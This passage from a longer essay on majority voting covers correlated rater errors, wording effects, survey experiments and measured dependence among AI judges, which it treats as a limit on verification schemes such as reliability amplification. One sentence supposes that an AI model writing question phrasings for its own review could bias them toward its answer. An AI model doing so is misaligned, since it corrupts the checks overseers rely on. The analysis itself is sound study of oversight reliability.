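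A reader of the proposal raised the more basic objection that voting makes failure even more likely on questions where an agent is already very likely to fail. With a failure rate of 60 percent, a majority of three fails 65 percent of the time and a majority of nine 73 percent.

Christiano's definitions exclude this case. He required a good agent to behave well on every input, so ε is the chance of drawing a bad agent and does not depend on the question. He treated agents that are mostly good but fail on a small fraction of inputs as a separate problem, *security amplification*. The reader recognised this but doubted that the two problems could be separated so neatly, because they expected bad behaviour to arise in response to a particular input.

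The objection is clearly right for human raters, since some questions are much harder than others, which an average error rate doesn't show. In one of Sasahara and colleagues' examples, 14 advisers are right 89 percent of the time on half the questions and 51 percent of the time on the rest. Their average accuracy is 70 percent, as before, but the majority is right on only 76 percent of questions instead of 94 percent.

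For the same reason, the contract could turn out much worse than the figures in the table. Suppose raters are wrong 90 percent of the time on 20 of the 400 passages and just under 6 percent of the time on the other 380. The average error rate is still 10 percent, and a single rater per passage returns about 40 wrong verdicts, 18 of them on the hard passages. With nine raters per passage, practically all the errors on the easy passages disappear, but the majority is wrong on all 20 of the hard ones.

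## Asking the same question in different words

Adding raters can't correct the majority vote on a passage that most people misjudge, but asking a different question about it sometimes can. Suppose a review form asks, "Does this clause fail to exclude liability for late delivery?" Some raters will misread the double negative and give the opposite of the answer they intend, whichever clause they are reading. Most of these errors should disappear if the form asks, "Is the seller still liable for late delivery?", because they came from the *phrasing*. A phrasing is one of several wordings of a question that are supposed to have the same correct answer.

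An error caused by a question's wording is systematic when every rater gets the same wording. Giving raters different phrasings makes it more like a random error, because each phrasing misleads people in its own way. One may contain a hard word, another may stress one side, and a third may list the options in an unhelpful order. If most of the phrasings are good, a majority vote can correct the errors caused by a bad one.

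Rewording a question does not help when raters lack the knowledge to answer it or hold a false belief. People who think the law forbids firing someone out of dislike will say so whether the question uses "fire", "dismiss" or "let go".

### How far wording moves answers

Survey researchers measure the effect of wording with *split-ballot experiments*, in which two random groups get different versions of a question. *Experiments in Question Wording, Form, and Context in Attitude Surveys, 1971-1980* (Schuman and Presser) collects the data from more than 200 experiments in 34 surveys. *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses* (Kalton and Schuman, 1982) describes one about crime. Of the respondents who read that individuals are more to blame for crime than social conditions, 59.6 percent agreed. Of those who read that social conditions are more to blame than individuals, 43.2 percent disagreed.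 The majority of a large panel would have blamed individuals under the first version but not under the second.

The experiment tested for *acquiescence*, a tendency to agree with a statement whatever its content. Rewording works well against this bias because its direction is predictable. If half the raters see a statement and the other half see its opposite, acquiescence biases their answers in opposite directions. Paraphrases of the original statement would all bias answers in the same direction, so one well-chosen opposite can correct for acquiescence better than several paraphrases.

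Rewording a question can change the answers a lot or hardly at all. Frankovic, in *Forbid Or Allow?*, describes an experiment published by Donald Rugg in 1941, in which 75 percent of Americans would not "allow" public speeches against democracy, but only 54 percent would "forbid" them. A majority opposed the speeches either way. A 1989 survey used the same two verbs to ask about a speech by a communist and found practically no gap, with 35 percent against allowing it and 34 percent for forbidding it. Frankovic adds that double-digit gaps are the exception.

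When wording does affect answers, however, the effect can last. *Replication of Two GSS Question Form Effect Experiments* (1988) reports that two effects found in an American survey in 1974 generally recurred in 1982. A larger sample would have measured these effects more precisely without removing them.

Wording also affects answers about plain facts. In a telephone experiment that Kalton and Schuman cite, interviewers asked whether a family's income was above a series of amounts. When they started at $5,000 and worked up, 37.5 percent of respondents reported an income of $15,000 or more. When they started at $25,000 and worked down, 63.7 percent did. Averaging the two results helps if the true figure lies between them, but otherwise it is no better than picking one version at random.

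Sometimes nearly everyone misreads a question. A survey about television asked people what proportion of their evening viewing time they spent on news programmes. Very few of the 246 respondents knew what "proportion" meant, and only one knew how to work it out. Simpler words would probably have helped. But in a check on a 1966 census, about one in six householders gave the wrong number of rooms, apparently because they used their own definition of a room instead of the official one. Rewording the question would not have helped anyone who ignored the official definition.

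Redundancy can also help within a single question. Kalton and Schuman describe experiments in which interviewers asked about health problems in the past year, using either a short question or a longer one that mentioned the topic twice. The longer question produced more reports of relevant health problems. The researchers thought that people understood it better, had more time to think and took it more seriously.

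### Framing

Rewording a question can reverse people's preferences even when both versions are easy to understand. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) gave university students a problem about a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between saving 200 people for certain and a one-in-three chance of saving all 600, and 72 percent preferred the certain option. Another group of 155 chose between the same options described as deaths, with either 400 people dying for certain or a one-in-three chance that nobody would die. Only 22 percent of this group preferred the certain option. Tversky and Kahneman explain that people often avoid risk when choosing between gains and seek it when choosing between losses.

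A panel of nine raters would favour the certain option 92 percent of the time if it read the first version, and reject it 97 percent of the time if it read the second. A verifier who used only one version would see a verdict that looks stable. If half of a large panel reads each version, the certain option gets about 47 percent of the votes. Comparing the two halves shows that the verdict depends on the wording. The near tie doesn't show which option is correct, since both save 200 people on average.

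Another of their problems has a better and a worse answer. They asked 150 people to make two choices, first between a sure gain of $240 and a 25 percent chance of winning $1,000, and then between a sure loss of $750 and a 75 percent chance of losing $1,000. The sure gain and the risky loss were chosen together by 73 percent of people. This pair gives a 25 percent chance of winning $240 and a 75 percent chance of losing $760. Only 3 percent chose the opposite pair, which is better in every respect because it gives a 25 percent chance of winning $250 and a 75 percent chance of losing $750.

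Tversky and Kahneman then showed 86 other people the two combinations already added up, and all 86 chose the better one. This phrasing removes the mistake that the other one causes, so averaging the answers to both would lose part of the improvement. A verifier who can tell which phrasing causes the mistake should drop it.

### A second answer from the same person

Asking one rater twice may be cheaper than finding another rater. Steegen et al. (2014) credit Vul and Pashler (2008) with showing that averaging one person's guesses improves accuracy, as the wisdom of crowds does across people.

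Herzog and Hertwig (2009), in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, assume that people who answer a question twice draw on roughly the same knowledge both times. The random part of their error changes, but the systematic part stays about the same. To change the systematic part too, people have to think about the question differently.

Herzog and Hertwig tested this on 101 students, who guessed the dates of 40 historical events from the 16th to the 19th century. Then 51 of them simply guessed again. The other 50 had to assume that their first guess was wrong and think of reasons why before guessing again. The table shows how much averaging the first guess with a second one improved accuracy, and how often the two guesses fell on opposite sides of the true date.

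| Second guess | Gain in accuracy | Guesses on opposite sides of the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Same person, no special instructions | 0.3 percentage points | 7.9% |
| Same person, after considering why the first guess might be wrong | 4.1 percentage points | 13.6% |
| Another randomly chosen person | 7.1 percentage points | 17.6% |

Researchers disagree about whether the special instructions cause the gain in accuracy. White and Antonakis, in *Quantifying Accuracy Improvement*, reanalysed the data with a measure that did not depend on how often people repeated their first guess, and the advantage of the instructions disappeared. Herzog and Hertwig (2013), in *The crowd within and the benefits of dialectical bootstrapping*, concede that the result depends on the measure. They report that people repeated their guess in about 20 percent of cases without the instructions and 1 percent with them.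 They argue that this reluctance to change one's mind is part of the problem, so a measure of accuracy should reflect it. Both sides agree that averaging two guesses from the same person helps somewhat. Herzog and Hertwig also note that simply letting time pass seems to increase the benefit.

These gains apply to numerical estimates, though. One guess may be too low and another too high, so their average can be close to the truth even if both are wrong. Yes-or-no answers can't be averaged this way. If a rater says yes to one phrasing and no to another, the votes cancel. Rephrasing the question for the same rater is therefore more useful for testing whether the answer is stable than for adding a vote.

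### Raters crossed with phrasings

A developer who can afford twelve answers to a question has to decide how many raters and phrasings to use. *Generalizability theory*, a method from educational measurement, helps with this choice. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) explains that the method splits the variance of scores among sources such as raters and tasks, then predicts how reliable other designs would be.

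Suppose every rater scores how sound a passage is, and the verifier averages the scores. If n_r raters each answer all n_p phrasings, the variance of the error in this average is

σ²(error) = σ²(qr)/n_r + σ²(qp)/n_p + σ²(res)/(n_r · n_p)

The question-by-rater component σ²(qr) measures how much raters differ on particular questions. For example, a tax lawyer may be unusually strict about tax clauses. The question-by-phrasing component σ²(qp) measures how much a phrasing shifts the answers to particular questions. The residual σ²(res) covers everything else, such as slips of attention. If each rater answers only one phrasing, the residual is divided by the total number of answers instead of n_r · n_p.

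*The Dice Roll Method* (2026) uses a formula of the same form to study which brands AI models recommend. The formula shows whether an audit needs more models or more repetitions, which a single reliability score can't do.

For illustration, let the three components be 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. These are the error variances for several designs:

| Design | Answers | Error variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 rater, 1 phrasing | 1 | 1.00 |
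| 12 raters, all on 1 phrasing | 12 | 0.36 |
| Unlimited raters, all on 1 phrasing | unlimited | 0.30 |
| 4 raters, each answering the same 3 phrasings | 12 | 0.19 |
| 12 raters, 4 on each of 3 phrasings | 12 | 0.16 |
| 12 raters, each answering the same 3 phrasings | 36 | 0.13 |
| 12 raters, each with a different phrasing | 12 | 0.08 |

If twelve raters all answer the same phrasing of a question, the error variance is 0.2/12 + 0.3 + 0.5/12, or about 0.36, of which 0.3 comes from the phrasing. Splitting the same raters over three phrasings reduces the phrasing term to 0.1 and the total to about 0.16, with no extra answers. Even four raters who each answer a different phrasing have an error variance of only 0.25, while raters who share one phrasing can't get below 0.3, however many there are.

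A developer who uses only one phrasing can't see this problem, because they can't separate the effect of the phrasing from real differences between the questions. If the variance between questions is 1, twelve raters on one phrasing appear to have a reliability of 0.96, where 1 is perfect, but their reliability across phrasings is 0.74. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) describes the same problem in essay grading, where raters who all grade one essay task seem more reliable than they are across tasks.

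The formula is enough for ranking passages from best to worst, because a rater who is equally severe on every passage doesn't change the order. Yes-or-no verdicts are different. They depend on whether a passage clears a fixed bar, and a severe rater or a leading phrasing can push it below. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) distinguishes relative from absolute reliability, and the absolute version counts all these additional components as error:

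σ²(r)/n_r + σ²(p)/n_p + σ²(rp)/(n_r · n_p)

σ²(r) is the variance between raters in severity, and σ²(p) is the variance between phrasings in how much they lead people towards one answer. The last component covers phrasings that affect some raters more than others. For instance, in one of Schuman and Presser's experiments, men were more likely than women to say they valued pay in a job, but only when respondents chose from a list.

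If σ²(r) and σ²(p) are both 0.1 and σ²(rp) is negligible, the error variance rises from 0.36 to 0.47 with one phrasing and from 0.16 to 0.20 with three. Suppose a sound passage deserves a score one unit above the bar and the errors are normally distributed. Twelve raters would then reject it about 7 percent of the time with one phrasing and 1.3 percent of the time with three.

These figures measure stability. The theory defines error as the distance from the average over all possible raters and phrasings, and that average may itself be wrong. For example, if people hold the mistaken belief about firing someone out of dislike however the question is worded, that belief adds nothing to the error variance.

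### Human raters and AI judges

Experiments with human raters suggest a smaller phrasing effect than the one in this example. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), Subasic, Levert and colleagues had ten freelance annotators rate 650 items under differently worded instructions, with at least three annotators per item. Their agreement, measured by *kappa* (1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement), was 0.80 on one version of the measure and 0.71 on another.

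Subasic and colleagues also cite a study in which paraphrasing the guidelines lowered agreement from 0.81 to 0.72, although the annotators had confirmed that the versions described the same task. Another study found a drop of about 0.11. If we treat kappa roughly as a correlation, the illustrative components imply a drop of 0.15, from 0.65 to 0.50. The benefit of extra phrasings may therefore be smaller than in the table, at least for careful raters such as the annotators Subasic and colleagues selected for their high success rates.

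Many developers now use AI models as judges in place of people, and wording seems to affect the models more than it affects people. The five models that Subasic and colleagues tested had an average kappa of 0.40 across five phrasings, compared with 0.89 when the wording stayed the same. This is hard to compare with the human result because they rescaled the human figures to run from 0 to 1, whereas kappa can be negative. The models included GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, which are no longer among the strongest.

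Even a majority vote over repeated trials can depend on how the question is phrased. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two AI judges compared pairs of responses 20 times under each of two equivalent instructions, and the majority preference changed with the instruction in 5 of 20 cases. Subasic and colleagues found that combining phrasings made verdicts considerably more stable, and that a selective method kept 86 percent of the full robustness with about twice the computation of one phrasing, instead of five times.

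An experiment should separate the effect of wording from a judge's ordinary inconsistency. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) therefore had 25 AI judges assess each of 880 items four times, twice under one instruction and twice under a reworded one. They subtracted the agreement between judgments made under the same instruction from the agreement between judgments made under different ones. Rewording reduced agreement on all four kinds of task, most of all when judges rated the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5. Bellibatlu and colleagues treat accuracy separately, so a judge that is wrong about every item in the same way under both instructions still gets a perfect stability score.

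### Whether two phrasings ask the same thing

If two phrasings ask different things, the answers can differ without either being wrong, and a majority vote combines answers to different questions. This can happen even when the phrasings are logically equivalent. Frankovic suggests that "forbid" sounds harsh while "allow" may imply approval, so someone can reasonably refuse both to forbid something and to allow it.

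When raters review a contract, the developer also has to decide what to reword. Bellibatlu and colleagues reword only the instruction and leave the text under review unchanged. This is safer, because a comma can change what a clause means, and a paraphrase may remove the flaw that raters are supposed to find. But rewording only the instruction can't correct a misreading of the clause. In research that Kalton and Schuman describe, people often took "weekday" to mean any day of the week, or any day except Sunday. If that word is in the clause, raters may misread it however the question is phrased.

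Similarity scores are a poor test of whether two phrasings are equivalent. Subasic and colleagues had an AI model write four variants of each instruction. Three human annotators then judged whether each pair required the same evaluation task and gave an average score of 76 out of 100. A program that compares meanings rated the pairs 0.93 out of 1 on average, but its scores barely predicted whether AI judges would give the same verdicts (correlation −0.11, not statistically significant).

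Replacing words with synonyms can also matter less than changing the sentence structure. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research (2026)* found that synonyms shifted an AI model's annotations by 3 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, while restructuring the clauses shifted them by 8 to 28 points relative to the other phrasings. Three versions of a question that differ only in synonyms may therefore be little better than one, but larger changes are more likely to alter the meaning.

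Some mistakes in rewording instructions are easy to catch automatically. Bellibatlu and colleagues check that both instructions allow the same answers, that "yes" means the same thing in both, that each uses vocabulary suited to its task, and that the two are not nearly identical. They acknowledge that passing these checks doesn't prove the instructions call for the same judgment. They had withdrawn an earlier version of their benchmark, in which one template reversed the meaning of yes and no, among other faults.

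A reversed phrasing would make a majority vote much less accurate. If nine raters each err 10 percent of the time, and three of them get a reversed question and nobody notices, the majority is wrong 8.7 percent of the time instead of 0.09 percent.

The developer can test phrasings on people by giving each one to a comparable random group. With 50 people per phrasing, a test could easily miss a 16-point effect like the one in the crime experiment, because chance alone gives the difference between the groups a standard deviation of up to 10 percentage points. Kalton and Schuman point out that a difference between two versions usually doesn't show which is better. To find out which is better, the developer needs some questions with known answers.

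A single author is likely to carry the same misunderstanding into every phrasing, and an AI model that writes phrasings for its own review could choose wording that favours its answer. Using several independent authors would reduce the risk of a shared misunderstanding. Combining more items may not be enough. Schuman and Presser (1977) found in *Question Wording as an Independent Variable in Survey Analysis* that building an index from several survey questions did not adequately solve the wording problem.

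### When asking again provably works

There are mathematical problems where asking further questions can overcome an error that never changes. In 1990, the computer scientists Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld described a method called *self-correction*. It applies, for example, to a linear function f, which satisfies

f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y)

for all x and y. Suppose a program P computes f correctly on most inputs but always gives the same wrong answer on a few. To find f(x), the method picks a random number r and calculates P(x + r) − P(r). If P is right on both inputs, the result is f(x + r) − f(r), which equals f(x).

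Let f(x) = 7x modulo 101, the remainder when 7x is divided by 101. The correct value of f(20) is 140 − 101 = 39, but suppose P always returns 50 for that input. Running P on 20 a hundred times gives 50 every time. With r = 33, the method instead runs P on 20 + 33 = 53 and on 33. If P is correct on both, it returns 68 and 29, and the difference is 39.

Suppose P is wrong on 5 of the 101 possible inputs. Both r and x + r are equally likely to be any of the 101, so each has a 5/101 chance of being a bad input. The chance that at least one is bad is at most 10/101, or about 10 percent. This holds for every x, including those on which P is always wrong, and the verifier doesn't need to know which inputs are bad. Repeating the calculation with new random numbers gives independent results, so the majority of nine is wrong less than 0.1 percent of the time.

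The method works because the random number moves both questions away from x, and an exact equation recovers the answer for x from the answers to those questions. Similar methods exist for low-degree polynomials, the kind of oracle for which Chen and colleagues need no robustness assumption. Paraphrases have no such equation, and they stay close to the original question, so a false belief about its subject affects all of them.

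Raters usually misjudge 20 of the contract's 400 passages, which is about the same share of bad inputs as P has. But the verifier can't work out the verdict on a hard passage from the verdicts on two random ones, because verdicts don't obey a similar equation. For example, correct verdicts on a payment clause and a confidentiality clause don't determine whether a delivery clause is sound.

The nearest equivalent for human judgment is to break a question into others whose answers settle it. To find out whether an employer may dismiss someone out of dislike, the verifier could ask whether the job is in Montana, whether the worker has contractual job security, and whether any law prohibits the motive. But these questions are not random, and every rater gets the same ones. If most raters think the law prohibits unfair motives in general, they will repeat that mistake on the question about motive.

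## Errors that raters share

Raters can make the same mistake without talking to each other. Kim surveyed strangers in three states, and about nine in ten people in each gave the same wrong answer about whether an employer can legally fire someone out of dislike. Errors are *correlated* when they occur together more often than they would by chance. If two raters each err on one question in three, chance would make them both wrong on one question in nine. If they are both wrong on one in five, they tend to fail on the same questions, and the second rater's agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

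### How strangers make the same mistake

Shared training is an obvious cause. Lawyers who learned from the same textbook repeat its errors, and a developer who trains every rater on the same worked examples passes on any mistake in them. Shared instructions can also cause shared errors. If the guidelines wrongly tell raters to flag every clause that limits liability, the raters who follow them most carefully will flag the largest number of sound clauses. Raters may also consult the same source. If five of them look up a point of law on the same outdated web page, their votes provide only one piece of evidence.

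A question can also mislead people with different schooling, sources and instructions. They may overlook the same exception simply because it is easy to miss. The best-known test of this comes from software engineering.

Engineers had hoped to make critical software reliable by having several teams write the same program separately and taking a majority vote of the programs' outputs, a method called *N-version programming*. The method assumes that the programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine write 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming object. Knight and Leveson told the students not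 to discuss the work, and they accepted each program only after it had passed a different set of 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on about 1 percent of inputs. But on 1,255 inputs, two or more programs failed. If the programs had failed independently, at the same individual rates, there would have been about 127 such inputs. On two inputs, eight programs failed.

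Voting would still have helped. The published counts imply that an average program failed on about 700 inputs in a million, and that at least two of three randomly chosen programs failed together on about 37. A majority vote among three would therefore have cut failures by a factor of about 19. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed on about 1 input in a million, cutting failures by a factor of more than 600.

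The students' backgrounds don't explain the shared faults, because these involved programs from both universities. Some were subtle, such as when four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but fails when a computer rounds. More than one student tested whether three points lie on a straight line by checking for an angle of 0 degrees, but forgot about 180 degrees. When Knight and Leveson asked which parts of the problem had been hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar.

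About half of the faults occurred in two or more programs. One explanation Knight and Leveson consider is that compilers and tests catch one-off slips but miss common misconceptions. Similarly, if a developer uses easy test questions to screen out careless raters, shared misconceptions could make up a larger part of the remaining errors.

Knight and Leveson stressed that their result applies to one problem and may not extend to others. Some supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accused them of misdescribing it. Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment could justify the assumption that versions fail independently for software that must almost never fail.

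### The limit of a growing panel

How far can a larger panel reduce errors if some questions mislead most people? Let S be a question drawn at random, and let p(S) be the probability that a randomly chosen rater answers it correctly. Assume that once the question is fixed, raters err independently. Then, as the number of raters n grows,

P(majority wrong) → P(p(S) < ½)

In words, the majority's error rate tends to the share of questions on which a typical rater is more often wrong than right.

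Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, gives a short proof. On any one question, a growing panel's majority is eventually right if p(S) is above one half and eventually wrong if it is below. Averaging over all questions gives the limit. (The proof assumes that no question splits people exactly in half, since the majority on such a question would remain a coin toss.)

In Aksu's version, S stands for everything the raters have in common, which can include the question, their instructions and that week's news. As the number of raters grows, the probability that the majority is wrong approaches the probability that these shared circumstances reduce the typical rater's chance of being right to below one half.

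The limit does not depend on the raters' average accuracy. Suppose raters are 75 percent accurate on four fifths of questions and 30 percent accurate on the rest, so their average accuracy is 66 percent. The table compares their majority vote with that of independent raters who are 66 percent accurate on every question.

| Raters | Majority wrong, easier questions | Majority wrong, harder questions | Majority wrong, all questions | If raters were 66% accurate on every question |
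|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 70% | 34% | 34% |
| 3 | 16% | 78% | 28% | 27% |
| 5 | 10% | 84% | 25% | 22% |
| 9 | 5% | 90% | 22% | 16% |
| 15 | 2% | 95% | 20% | 10% |
| 101 | practically 0 | practically 100% | 20% | 0.05% |

With three raters, the two situations are hard to tell apart. With fifteen, the mixed group makes twice as many errors, almost all of them on the harder questions. A single rater gets a harder question wrong 70 percent of the time, and a majority vote of fifteen gets it wrong 95 percent of the time. Adding more than fifteen raters helps very little.

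The wrong answers are also very stable. Two separate panels of fifteen raters agree on about 90 percent of the harder questions, nearly always on the wrong answer. Across all questions, a verifier who tests stability by asking again would see agreement rise from 62 percent with single raters to 95 percent with panels, while accuracy rises only from 66 to 80 percent.

Shared errors also make unanimous votes less convincing. Sasahara and colleagues point out that a unanimous panel looks the same whether everyone is right or everyone is wrong, and that correlated errors can make unanimous mistakes more common than they would be if raters erred independently. When three independent raters each err 10 percent of the time, about one unanimous vote in 730 is wrong. In the contract with 20 passages that most raters misjudge, the average error rate is also 10 percent, but about one unanimous vote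 in 23 is wrong.

### The effective number of raters

A common way to describe the loss from correlation is the *effective number of raters*, the number of independent raters whose average would vary as much as that of the actual panel. For n raters, it is

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between two raters' errors. If q is the average error rate, then

ρ = (P(both wrong) − q²) / (q(1 − q))

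The first formula comes from comparing variances. If the raters are independent, the share of wrong votes has variance q(1 − q)/n. Correlation multiplies this variance by 1 + (n − 1)ρ, which has the same effect as dividing the number of raters by that factor.

In the example above, two raters are both wrong on 14.8 percent of questions. If their errors were independent, this would be 0.34², or 11.6 percent. The correlation ρ is therefore about 0.14, which makes fifteen raters worth about five independent ones. No panel is worth more than 1/ρ, or about seven. In Aksu's example, a thousand raters with a correlation of 0.1 are worth about ten.

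These numbers measure how much the vote share varies, but they are a poor guide to how often the majority is right. That depends on whether p(S) falls below one half for any question. If p(S) is above one half for every question, the majority still approaches certainty as the panel grows, and correlation only slows it. If p(S) is below one half for some questions, those questions set a floor on the error rate that adding raters cannot remove.

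Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, studies a model in which each rater copies a common source with probability π and otherwise judges alone. If the source is exactly as accurate as the raters, the correlation between two raters' votes is π², because their votes are linked only when both copy the source.

Suppose the raters and the source are each right 70 percent of the time, and π is the probability that a rater follows the source. When the source is wrong, a rater gets the answer right only by ignoring it and judging correctly, which has probability 0.7(1 − π). This is above one half as long as π is below about 0.286. Karge's condition, which also covers questions with more than two answers, is that π must be less than Δ/(1 + Δ), where Δ is the correct answer's lead over any wrong answer among raters who judge alone. Here Δ is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, which gives the same threshold.

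The table shows how often the majority is wrong just below and just above this threshold.

| Raters | Each copies the source 25% of the time | Each copies the source 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 15 | 13% | 16% |
| 101 | 9% | 17% |
| 1,001 | 1.7% | 22% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 30% |

If raters copy the source 30 percent of the time, adding raters lowers the error rate at first and then raises it. A very large panel is wrong exactly when the source is wrong, so it is no better than a single rater. If they copy it 25 percent of the time, the error rate eventually falls to zero, but very slowly.

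The correlations in the two cases are 0.06 and 0.09, which a developer could hardly tell apart in practice. They limit the effective number of raters to 16 and 11. Panels of about that many independent raters would be wrong 5 and 8 percent of the time, whereas the true limits are 0 and 30 percent.

### The one-factor model

In practice, questions are unlikely to fall into two neat groups. The *one-factor model* lets them vary smoothly from easy to very misleading. It gives each question a hidden number W, drawn from a standard normal distribution, with higher values for more misleading questions. Rater i then has the score

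√r · W + √(1 − r) · ε_i

where ε_i is another standard normal number, drawn separately for each rater. The rater answers correctly if the score is at most Φ⁻¹(p), the cutoff that makes the average accuracy p. (Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.) The *latent correlation* r is the correlation between two raters' scores.

Take 70 percent accuracy and a latent correlation of 0.3. On an average question, with W = 0, about 73 percent of raters are right. At W = 1 about 49 percent are right, and at W = 2 only 25 percent. The typical rater falls below one half when W exceeds Φ⁻¹(p)/√r, or about 0.96. The limit on the majority's error rate is therefore the probability of such a question:

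Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√r) = Φ(−0.524/0.548) ≈ 0.17

In one example, a single rater is wrong 30 percent of the time, and a panel of any size is still wrong at least 17 percent of the time. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) derives the formula behind this example, and the table applies it to other values.

| Accuracy of one rater | Floor at latent correlation 0.1 | At 0.3 | At 0.6 |
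|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 5% | 17% | 25% |
| 90% | 0.003% | 1% | 5% |

With an error floor of 1 percent, a contract of 400 passages will have about four wrong verdicts, however many raters the developer pays for. A majority vote of thirteen equally accurate raters whose errors were independent would average 0.04 wrong verdicts across the same 400 passages.

The ρ in the effective-number formula is the correlation between raters' errors. It is weaker than the latent correlation because each answer counts only as correct or incorrect. At 70 percent accuracy, a latent correlation of 0.3 corresponds to a correlation between errors of about 0.18.

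The conclusion is also partly built into the model. A normal distribution has no upper limit, so there are always a few questions misleading enough that most raters get them wrong. Aksu proves that any positive correlation therefore creates a floor on the majority's error rate in this model, while in other models it may only slow convergence. The floor can be negligible, as it is for raters who are 90 percent accurate with a latent correlation of 0.1. Measurement is needed to determine whether real questions mislead most people.

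### A crowd that stops improving

Stinson, van den Bosch and colleagues (2025), in *Collective inference of the truth of propositions from crowd probability judgments*, collected data that can show such a limit in people. They recruited US citizens through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and 376 completed the study. Each judged the same 1,200 claims about history, geography, science, politics, sport and the arts, half of them true and half false, for a total of 451,200 ratings. Participants had 20 seconds per claim to click on a scale from 0 to 1 to show how probable they thought it was.

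A single person's rating fell on the right side of 0.5 about 62 percent of the time. The majority vote approached 70 percent accuracy with ten or more ratings per claim. If raters were independent and each 62 percent accurate, a majority vote of 11 would reach about 80 percent accuracy, and a vote of 101 would reach 99 percent.

The limit theorem suggests that the plateau was low because the majority view was wrong on roughly 30 percent of the claims. For example, if people were 74 percent accurate on seven tenths of the claims and 34 percent accurate on the rest, their average accuracy would be 62 percent. A majority vote among eleven people would be right 71 percent of the time, and a majority vote among a very large group 70 percent.

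Stinson and colleagues also tried methods that use people's stated probabilities instead of turning them into yes-or-no votes.

| Method | Ratings per claim | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One randomly chosen person | 1 | 62% |
| Majority vote | 10 or more | about 70% |
| Average of stated probabilities | 10 | 73% |
| Average of stated probabilities | 100 | 75% |
| Average of log odds | 50 or more | 77% |
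| Average of log odds, adjusted for each person | 50 or more | 82% |
| Statistical model of each person's rating habits | 50 or more | 83% |

The log odds of a probability x are ln(x/(1 − x)), which become very large or very negative near certainty. A person who is 99 percent sure therefore counts as much as about eleven people who are 60 percent sure. The adjusted version uses 600 claims with known answers to correct each person's bias and overconfidence. The statistical model in the last row estimates people's rating habits and the truth of the claims together, without known answers, but it needs many ratings from each person.

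These gains show that the 30 percent error floor is a limit of majority voting. The same people's confidence and individual reliability provided information beyond their votes. Even so, the best of these methods was wrong about one claim in six.

The stated probabilities also give direct evidence that raters are not independent. If people's ratings were accurate and independent, adding up their log odds would give the right probability for each claim. Stinson and colleagues found that the sums were far too confident, which they attribute to people drawing on overlapping parts of the limited evidence about each claim. Averages of the log odds were not confident enough, so the overlap was not complete.

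Stinson and colleagues randomly assigned people to seven conditions with different incentives. Some conditions showed people the correct answer after every claim, and some rewarded them with imaginary coins. The accuracy of the combined judgments did not differ significantly between the conditions.

### Panels of AI judges

Recent measurements show even stronger dependence among AI judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Kohli treated the most common label among 100 human annotators as the correct answer.

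The correlation between two models' errors was 0.39 on average, which makes the nine models worth

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.18

independent ones. The majority was right 72.0 percent of the time, barely more than the best single model at 71.8 percent. Kohli also simulated nine independent judges with the same error patterns on easy, medium and hard items, and they reached about 94 percent. All nine real judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, where independence would predict fewer than one. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9 percent of the time.

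Models from different developers were not much more independent than models from the same developer. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had an error correlation of 0.60, compared with 0.44 for the two OpenAI models. For six of the nine judges, removing just that judge made the majority vote slightly more accurate.

Changing the instruction hardly affected the effective number. It was 2.17 with a reworded instruction and 2.15 with the answer options reversed, and it fell to 1.94 when Kohli asked the models to reason step by step. All nine judges got the same instruction each time, so these results don't show what would happen if each judge received a different one.

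Some of the 51 shared errors may not be errors at all. In 22 of them, no label had the support of more than half the human annotators, so the models may have chosen a defensible reading. But ambiguity can't explain everything. Kohli also tested the models on a task with fixed correct answers, in which they had to pick the better of two responses, and the effective number was again about two. The majority was right 92.7 percent of the time and the best single judge 95.5 percent. (A developer would need known answers to find out which judge is best.)

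Li and Hai collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on questions with known answers. The models had to approve or reject factual claims, solutions to maths problems, computer programs, and answers that might repeat a popular misconception. Among openly available models from different families, the latent correlation averaged about 0.6. In the one-factor model with that correlation, even an unlimited panel of judges who are each 80 percent accurate would be wrong about 14 percent of the time, more than two thirds of a single judge's error rate.

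Repeated answers from one model had a median latent correlation of 1.00, and taking the majority of three such answers barely reduced the losses from wrong decisions. A vote among copies of one AI system, as in Christiano's reliability amplification, may therefore correct little more than random variation in that system's answers.

Measured correlations help predict how a panel will perform. Li and Hai estimated the correlations from half the questions and used them to predict each panel's losses on the other half. Their predictions explained 97 percent of the variation, compared with 84 percent when they assumed independence.

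### How far this carries over to people

People may well share fewer errors than AI models do. Kohli repeated the calculation with human labels and found that ten people were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent raters, depending on the task. The nine models were worth between 2.2 and 2.5 on the same tasks.

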